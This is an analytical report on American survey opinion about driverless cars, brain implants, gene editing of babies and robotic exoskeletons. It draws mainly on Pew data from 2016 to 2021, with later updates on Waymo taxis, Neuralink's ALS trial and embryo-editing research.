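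Asked about government regulation of driverless cars, 55% of respondents worried more that it would not go far enough and 43% that it would go too far. This gap is too large to be due to chance, unlike the one for facial recognition. Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to answer "not far enough" (69% to 39%). More people said the companies developing the cars should have a major role in setting standards (62%) than said the federal government should (53%).

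Opinion varied by type of vehicle. More people opposed than favoured driverless 18-wheeler trucks (59% to 20%) and buses (43% to 34%), but slightly more favoured than opposed driverless taxis and ride-sharing vehicles (41% to 34%) and delivery vehicles (42% to 34%). Some people might accept a limited taxi service without wanting driverless cars to be widespread, which could explain why taxis had more supporters than opponents even though 44% called driverless passenger cars a bad idea.

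### Familiarity worked in opposite directions

People who had heard a lot about driverless cars were four times as likely to call them a good idea as people who had heard nothing. Support for facial recognition by police hardly varied with how much people had heard about it, but opposition did.

| Had heard or read | Facial recognition: good | Bad | Not sure | Driverless cars: good | Bad | Not sure |
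|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lot | 47% | 40% | 13% | 45% | 34% | 20% |
| A little | 47% | 27% | 27% | 22% | 50% | 29% |
| Nothing | 41% | 16% | 42% | 11% | 38% | 50% |

For both technologies, people who had heard more were more likely to have an opinion. Among those with an opinion, 28% of people who had heard nothing about facial recognition viewed it negatively, compared with 46% of people who had heard a lot. For driverless cars, the negative share fell from 78% among people who had heard nothing to 43% among those who had heard a lot.

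Part of the explanation is probably who pays attention. In 2017, men and college graduates were more likely than others to have heard a lot about driverless vehicles, and were also more enthusiastic about them. The content of the news may matter too. Pew Research Center found that 34% of people who had heard a lot about the vehicles said that what they had heard was mostly positive, compared with 15% of those who had heard a little.

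In 2019, Smith found that 40% of those who had heard a lot about facial recognition thought it very effective at identifying individuals, compared with 18% of those who had heard a little. If that still held in 2021, opposition among the well-informed may have had more to do with what police could do with a system that works than with reports of its mistakes. As with the social media algorithms, though, these differences don't establish that information changed anyone's mind.

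### Driverless taxis since the survey

In 2021 companies were still testing driverless cars in a few cities, and nobody could buy a fully autonomous one. The technology has since reached the public mainly as a taxi service. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, offers driverless rides in 11 cities, including San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to Gizmodo's *Most Americans Believe Driverless Cars Are Coming for Everyone Else*. InsideEVs reported that Waymo provides nearly half a million paid rides a week. Tesla, Mercedes-Benz and Ford sell cars that partly drive themselves, but a person generally still has to supervise them.

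Driverless taxis were among the more popular uses of driverless vehicles in 2021, but they now operate without some of the safeguards people wanted, such as dedicated lanes and a person at the wheel.

Few Americans have ridden in a driverless car. Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (2026) reports a survey from 17 to 23 February 2026. Batur and Pendyala, transportation researchers at Arizona State University, put the share at about one in fourteen, based on a survey of 8,567 adults in February and March 2026. Gizmodo reports a Gallup figure of about one in ten. Differences in samples and in what people count as a driverless car could explain the range.

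Pew Research Center's 2026 questions about driverless cars covered experience and comfort, so they don't update the 2022 report's finding that 44% thought the cars would be bad for society. Of people who had ridden in one, 40% said they would be extremely or very comfortable doing so, compared with 5% of those who had not. These figures imply that about 7% of all adults would be that comfortable. A ride may well reassure people, but those who were already comfortable were also more likely to take one.

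Polls by YouGov, which surveys a panel of volunteers, give little evidence that the public has become more favorable to driverless cars since 2021. YouGov's *Driverless Cars*, a survey of 1,164 adult citizens in September 2025, found 25% very or somewhat enthusiastic about their development. Pew found 40% at least somewhat enthusiastic in 2017, although the two samples are not strictly comparable. Another poll, reported in YouGov's *Americans warm to driverless cars, though skepticism remains*, found 37% interested in riding in one, the same share as in Pew's 2021 survey. Fewer people were unwilling (52%, compared with Pew's 63%), but some people in the YouGov poll gave neither answer.

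Some recent headlines are based on Pew's old data. HealthDay's *Most Americans Say They Don't Trust Driverless Cars* (2026) covers a new University of California San Diego study of answers that Pew's panel gave in late 2021, before most of today's driverless taxi services existed.

In a survey covered by InsideEVs, about 30% of parents in Waymo's service areas said they would let their children ride in a driverless taxi, compared with 12% of parents in cities without Waymo. Seeing the cars every day may have made parents more trusting, or Waymo may have started in cities where people were already more open to them.

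## Brain implants, gene editing of babies and robotic exoskeletons

The other half of Pew's sample considered three ways of enhancing human abilities. Most rejected brain implants, while opinion on gene editing was evenly split and opinion on exoskeletons leaned positive. Pew also asked whether people would want brain implants or exoskeletons for themselves, and gene editing for their own baby.

| Enhancement | Good idea for society | Bad idea | Not sure | Would want it | Would not want it |
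|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain chip implants for faster thinking | 13% | 56% | 31% | 20% | 78% |
| Gene editing to reduce a baby's disease risk | 30% | 30% | 39% | 48% | 49% |
| Exoskeletons for manual work | 33% | 24% | 42% | 45% | 54% |

No more than 8% of respondents had heard a lot about any of the three technologies. Most had heard nothing about the implants (62%) or the exoskeletons (57%), and 44% had heard nothing about this use of gene editing. Many respondents were therefore judging an idea they had just learned about from Pew's description.

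### Treatment and enhancement

The line between treating an illness and enhancing a healthy person is often blurry, according to Pew Research Center's *U.S. Public Wary of Biomedical Technologies to ‘Enhance’ Human Abilities* (2016), which covers an earlier survey. Ethicists disagree about how to classify vaccines, because they work on healthy people but do so by preventing disease. Editing an embryo's genes to lower its risk of disease is hard to classify for the same reason.

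In 2021 Pew asked whether people favoured or opposed nine other uses of the three technologies:

| Use | Favour | Oppose | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exoskeletons to improve life for people with physical limitations | 79% | 6% | 14% |
| Implants to give paralysed people more movement | 77% | 8% | 14% |
| Exoskeletons to help firefighters lift in emergencies | 77% | 7% | 14% |
| Gene editing to treat a serious disease a person has now | 71% | 10% | 18% |
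| Implants to treat age-related mental decline | 64% | 13% | 21% |
| Implants to turn thoughts into text on a screen | 32% | 34% | 32% |
| Implants to search the internet by thinking | 25% | 42% | 31% |
| Exoskeletons to give people more strength for recreation | 20% | 49% | 30% |
| Gene editing to make a baby more attractive | 5% | 74% | 20% |

Most people favoured every use that was clearly a treatment. While 77% favoured implants for paralysis, 13% called implants for faster thinking good for society. Part of this gap comes from the difference between the two questions, since a person can favour a use without wanting it to be widespread. But only 25% favoured searching the internet by thought, which was in the same list as the treatment of paralysis.

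Exoskeletons for firefighters are the exception. They would make healthy people stronger than usual, which is enhancement, yet the idea was as popular as treating paralysis. People seem to have cared less about whether the user was ill than about whether someone badly needed the help.

Turning thoughts into text had little support, although it would be a treatment for people who cannot speak or type. Rainie and colleagues mention a patient with a severe spinal cord injury who had already used an implant to do this. But the survey question did not mention patients, so many respondents may have pictured healthy people composing messages in their heads.

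Opinions depended on the method as well as the purpose. When Pew asked about changing human abilities without naming a method, 47% of adults said they would be excited if some people could process information "far more quickly and accurately", and 23% said they would be concerned. The description of implants presented the same ability in almost the same words but also mentioned surgery and a chip in the brain, and just 13% called that a good idea. Much of the resistance was therefore probably to the chip rather than to faster thinking. The difference was smaller for physical strength, perhaps because a worker can take an exoskeleton off. The ability excited 44% of adults, and 33% called exoskeletons a good idea.

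### Brain implants

Half of respondents said they would "definitely" not want an implant for faster thinking, and another 28% said they "probably" would not. Yet 62% thought implants would make people more productive at their jobs, and 59% thought they would lead to innovation and problem-solving. Respondents were less optimistic about people's judgment and decisions, which 24% expected to improve and 31% expected to get worse.

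Respondents gave more weight to the risks of brain implants than to the benefits. 78% expected companies or doctors to use the implants before anyone fully understood their effects on health, and 70% thought the implants would go too far in eliminating natural differences between people. About half (52%) thought hackers would get at people's information "a lot of the time", and a similar share (51%) thought the implants would cause unwanted changes to the brain that often. Around nine in ten expected each of these two problems at least "some of the time", but that means little because the only milder answer was "rarely or never".

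Six in ten respondents thought most people would feel pressure to get an implant if implants became widespread. At least 38% must have expected this pressure while not wanting an implant themselves. They may not have seen a right to refuse as much protection, since a worker who refuses could lose out to colleagues who accept. Some states had already banned employers from requiring workers to have microchips or other implants. A majority (57%) also expected implants to widen the gap between richer and poorer Americans, while 10% expected them to narrow it.

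Brain implants would be more acceptable to 59% of respondents if people could turn the effects on and off, and to 53% if doctors could put them in place without surgery. These conditions address personal control and bodily risk, but they would do less about social pressure, because an employer who expects workers to have the chip may also expect them to leave it on.

Women were more negative than men, with only 6% calling the implants a good idea, compared with 20% of men. Education made almost no difference. Even among adults under 30, only 18% said "good idea". People who had heard at least a little about the implants were not much more positive than those who had heard nothing (19% said "good idea", against 9%), and the two groups were equally likely to call them a bad idea.

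### Gene editing of babies

More people would want gene editing for their own baby (48%) than thought its widespread use would be good for society (30%), so at least 18% would have wanted it for their baby without endorsing widespread use. These views can be consistent, because widespread use could change what everyone expects of parents, whereas one family's decision protects one child. In the survey, 73% thought most parents would feel pressure to edit their baby's genes, and 55% thought the income gap would grow.

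People with a child under 18 at home were less willing to use gene editing than other adults (42% against 50%), a difference that is probably too large to be due to sampling chance. Pew did not ask why. Parents may find it easier to imagine something going wrong with their own child, but the gap could also reflect other differences between the two groups, such as age.

The largest majority in this part of the survey, 84%, agreed that even if some people used gene editing appropriately, others would use it in morally unacceptable ways. This is easy to agree with because a single unscrupulous clinic would make it true. Respondents could decide for themselves what was unacceptable, and some may have been thinking of editing for attractiveness, which 74% opposed.

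How many people expected gene editing to bring benefits depended on how Pew asked. When the question was whether it would or would not help people live longer and better lives, 65% said it would. When Pew asked whether people's quality of life would be better, worse or about the same, only 39% said better and 40% said about the same. At least a quarter of respondents therefore predicted longer and better lives but not a better quality of life. Some may have been thinking of the edited babies in the first case and of everybody in the second. Others may have thought a benefit was likely but small. Similarly, the large majorities who expected various harms did not necessarily expect large ones.

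Three changes would each have made gene editing more acceptable to about half of respondents:

| Condition | More acceptable | No difference | Less acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only adults who can consent receive it, not babies | 53% | 34% | 11% |
| People can choose which diseases it affects | 49% | 34% | 15% |
| The effects do not pass to future generations | 48% | 34% | 16% |

The most popular change would rule out editing babies, so it isn't a safeguard for the practice. The third change concerns germline editing, in which a person passes the altered genes on to descendants. Scientists have long warned that this could change the human gene pool. It is not clear why 16% thought gene editing would be less acceptable if the altered genes were not inherited, but some may have wanted their grandchildren to have the same protection.

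In an earlier Pew survey, support for editing a baby's genes depended heavily on the purpose. Lab Manager's *Public Views of Gene Editing for Babies* reports that, of 2,537 adults surveyed in April and May 2018, 72% said it was appropriate to treat a serious disease the baby would have at birth, 60% to reduce the risk of disease later in life, and 19% to make the baby more intelligent. The 60% is not directly comparable with the 2021 result, which was about half as high, because calling a use "appropriate" is less of a commitment than calling its widespread use good for society. Almost everyone in 2018 also chose a side, whereas 39% in 2021 were not sure.

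### Robotic exoskeletons

More people supported robotic exoskeletons than opposed them, but the largest group was unsure. Most people expected practical benefits, with 70% saying workers would have fewer injuries and 65% saying more people would be able to do manual jobs. Even larger shares expected workers to lose strength by relying on the devices (73%) and employers to lay off some workers (81%). About as many expected driverless cars to put drivers out of work.

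Only 32% thought conditions for workers would improve overall, while 31% thought they would get worse. At least 38% must have expected fewer injuries without expecting better conditions. Besides fearing layoffs, some of these people may have thought that employers would give stronger workers more to lift. Exoskeletons would be more acceptable to 59% if employers could use them only to improve safety and not to increase productivity, and to 68% if operating one required a licence.

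Forty percent of respondents said companies should make exoskeletons only if they fit a wide range of bodies, even at a higher cost, while 17% said it was fine to fit typical manual workers and keep the cost down. Nearly all the rest were unsure.

People with less education, who are more likely to do manual work, were less keen on exoskeletons. Among those with a high school education or less, 25% called the devices a good idea and 31% a bad one, compared with 45% and 14% of those with postgraduate degrees. Lawyers and teachers will never have to wear the devices, so they can welcome them more easily than warehouse workers, who have to think about job losses. Men were also more than twice as likely as women to call exoskeletons a good idea (46% vs. 21%).

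The link between familiarity and approval was clearer for exoskeletons than for brain implants or gene editing. Of people who had heard at least a little about exoskeletons, 48% called them a good idea, compared with 22% of those who had heard nothing. Men and graduates were also more favourable, and if they were more likely to have heard of exoskeletons, that may explain some of the difference.

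### Religion and "meddling with nature"

For each enhancement, respondents chose between saying that the idea "is meddling with nature and crosses a line we should not cross" and saying that humans are always trying to better themselves and this idea is no different. The table gives the share who chose "meddling with nature".

| Religious commitment | Brain implants | Gene editing | Exoskeletons |
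|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 63% | 52% | 36% |
| High | 81% | 72% | 48% |
| Medium | 63% | 53% | 38% |
| Low | 50% | 36% | 20% |

Many people who chose the first statement do not seem to have reached a moral verdict, although the statement sounds like one. Anyone convinced that exoskeletons cross a line we should not cross ought to call their widespread use a bad idea, but 36% chose the statement and only 24% said "bad idea". For gene editing the figures were 52% and 30%, so at least 22% of respondents said it crossed the line but did not call it a bad idea.

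Pew Research Center's 2016 survey, which used nearly the same two statements, also asked directly about morality. For brain implants, 51% chose "meddling with nature", but 37% called the implants morally unacceptable and 38% were not sure. For gene editing, 46% chose "meddling" and 30% called it morally unacceptable. Therefore, at least a quarter of those who chose "meddling" for implants, and at least a third of those who chose it for gene editing, did not call the technology morally unacceptable.

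The pairing of the statements probably explains part of this. A person might think a brain chip is very different from earlier forms of self-improvement and still find it acceptable, but neither statement expresses that view. The first statement also combines a claim about nature with a claim about what people should do. Respondents also had no "not sure" option, so those with only a vague discomfort had to choose a side.

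Still, some of the objections were moral. In 2016, Pew Research Center asked people who thought gene editing was morally unacceptable to explain why in their own words. 34% wrote about altering God's plan, and 26% about going against nature or crossing a line. Among those who found implants unacceptable, 21% mentioned God's plan, including some who cited the "mark of the beast" from the Book of Revelation, and 19% mentioned nature. Another 17% worried about nefarious uses, such as hacking or control by people in power, which is an objection to how implants might be used rather than to the implants themselves.

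In 2021, 57% of highly religious people favoured gene editing to treat a disease a person already has, but 72% said that editing a baby's genes to reduce later risk of disease was meddling with nature. At least 29% held both views, which suggests that they objected to this use of gene editing and not to the technique itself. But highly religious people were also more cautious in general. Rainie and colleagues report that only 36% of them would want to use an exoskeleton, compared with 59% of people with low religious commitment. The objection about meddling with nature does not easily explain this gap, because an exoskeleton is a removable lifting device.

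Religion can't be the whole explanation, since half of people with low religious commitment and 39% of atheists also said implants were meddling with nature. The phrase is best understood as covering both moral objection and unease. The answers are useful for comparing technologies or groups, but the 63% who said this about implants overstates how many Americans thought them immoral.

### Who should set the rules

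| | Implants | Gene editing | Exoskeletons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Want a higher testing standard than the existing one | 83% | 80% | 72% |
| Want federal agencies to have a major role in setting standards | 44% | 41% | 35% |
| Want the companies developing it to have a major role | 46% | 44% | 55% |
| Want the people who get or use it to have a major role | 65% | 55% | 67% |
| Worry more that government will not go far enough | 50% | 51% | 48% |
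| Worry more that government will go too far | 47% | 47% | 49% |

Large majorities wanted stricter standards than the existing ones, though the survey did not tell respondents what those were. Respondents trusted professionals more than government. Doctors who implant the chips (64%) and medical scientists who provide gene editing (67%) were among the most popular choices for a major role in setting standards. More than half also wanted "people who get" gene editing to have a major role. Since embryos cannot take part, these respondents may have been thinking of parents or adult patients.

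At least 39% of respondents wanted stricter testing of implants but did not want federal agencies to have a major role in setting standards for their use. Stricter testing may be hard to achieve without such a role, because a federal agency, the Food and Drug Administration, decides whether companies may test and sell these devices.

Americans were almost evenly split on regulation overall, but the parties were far apart. For each enhancement, 62% to 67% of Republicans worried more that government regulation would go too far, while 63% to 65% of Democrats worried more that it would not go far enough. These shares barely changed from one technology to the next, which suggests that people answered mainly from their general views of government.

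### Changes since 2016

Pew surveyed 4,726 adults about human enhancement in March 2016, online and by mail, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. The questions on implants and gene editing were similar but not identical to those in the 2021 survey.

| | 2016 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Would not want a brain implant | 66% | 78% |
| Implants are meddling with nature | 51% | 63% |
| Implants would make people more productive at work | 55% | 62% |
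| Implants would lead to innovation | 51% | 59% |
| Had heard nothing about such implants | 61% | 62% |
| Would want gene editing for their own baby | 48% | 48% |
| Gene editing is meddling with nature | 46% | 52% |

The rise in the share of people who would refuse an implant is too large to be sampling chance, but the new wording could account for much of it. In 2016 Pew described a "much improved ability to concentrate and process information" and told respondents that doctors were developing implants for people with an illness or disability. The 2021 description didn't mention patients and described far faster and more accurate thinking. People in 2016 were already warier of stronger effects. 47% thought an implant was appropriate if it kept people at their own mental peak, but only 30% thought so if it took them far above any human to date. The share expecting benefits also rose between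 the surveys, which makes sense if respondents in 2021 were picturing a more powerful device. News about implants is a less likely explanation, since awareness hardly changed.

The share of highly religious people who said implants were meddling with nature also rose, from 65% in 2016 to 81% in 2021, according to Pew Research Center.

Willingness to use gene editing did not change, but a change in Pew's wording may have hidden some hardening of opinion against it. In 2016, Pew warned respondents that children could inherit the edited genes and that this could eventually alter the whole population. About half of respondents that year said such an effect would make gene editing less acceptable. Pew dropped the warning in 2021, which should have made the idea more attractive, yet the share calling gene editing meddling with nature rose by 6 points.

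### Implant trials and embryo editing in 2026

Brain implants are still experimental, and the most prominent work is on treatment. Dent (2026) reports in *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* that Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, has FDA permission for a pivotal trial in patients with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyses people. A pivotal trial is meant to supply the main evidence of safety and effectiveness that a company needs to apply to sell a device. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the company announced the decision on 25 November and has worked with more than 30 participants. A robot inserts flexible threads into the brain to record its activity, and software interprets the signals so that the person can control a computer. Neuralink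 said in 2025 that its first participant with ALS could type using only brain signals.

In the 2021 survey, 77% favoured implants to help paralysed people move. This is the survey's best guide to support for this trial, though the trial involves controlling a computer rather than regaining movement.

Embryo editing is at an earlier stage. Origin Genomics, a New York startup, is testing a way to repair disease-causing genes in human embryos and hopes to show that the benefits outweigh the risks (Stein, 2026, *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*). Such repair is closer to the treatment that 72% found appropriate in 2018 than to the general reduction in risk that divided the public in 2021. The research itself may be harder for people to accept, since only 33% in the 2018 survey said it would be appropriate to test on human embryos to develop gene editing.
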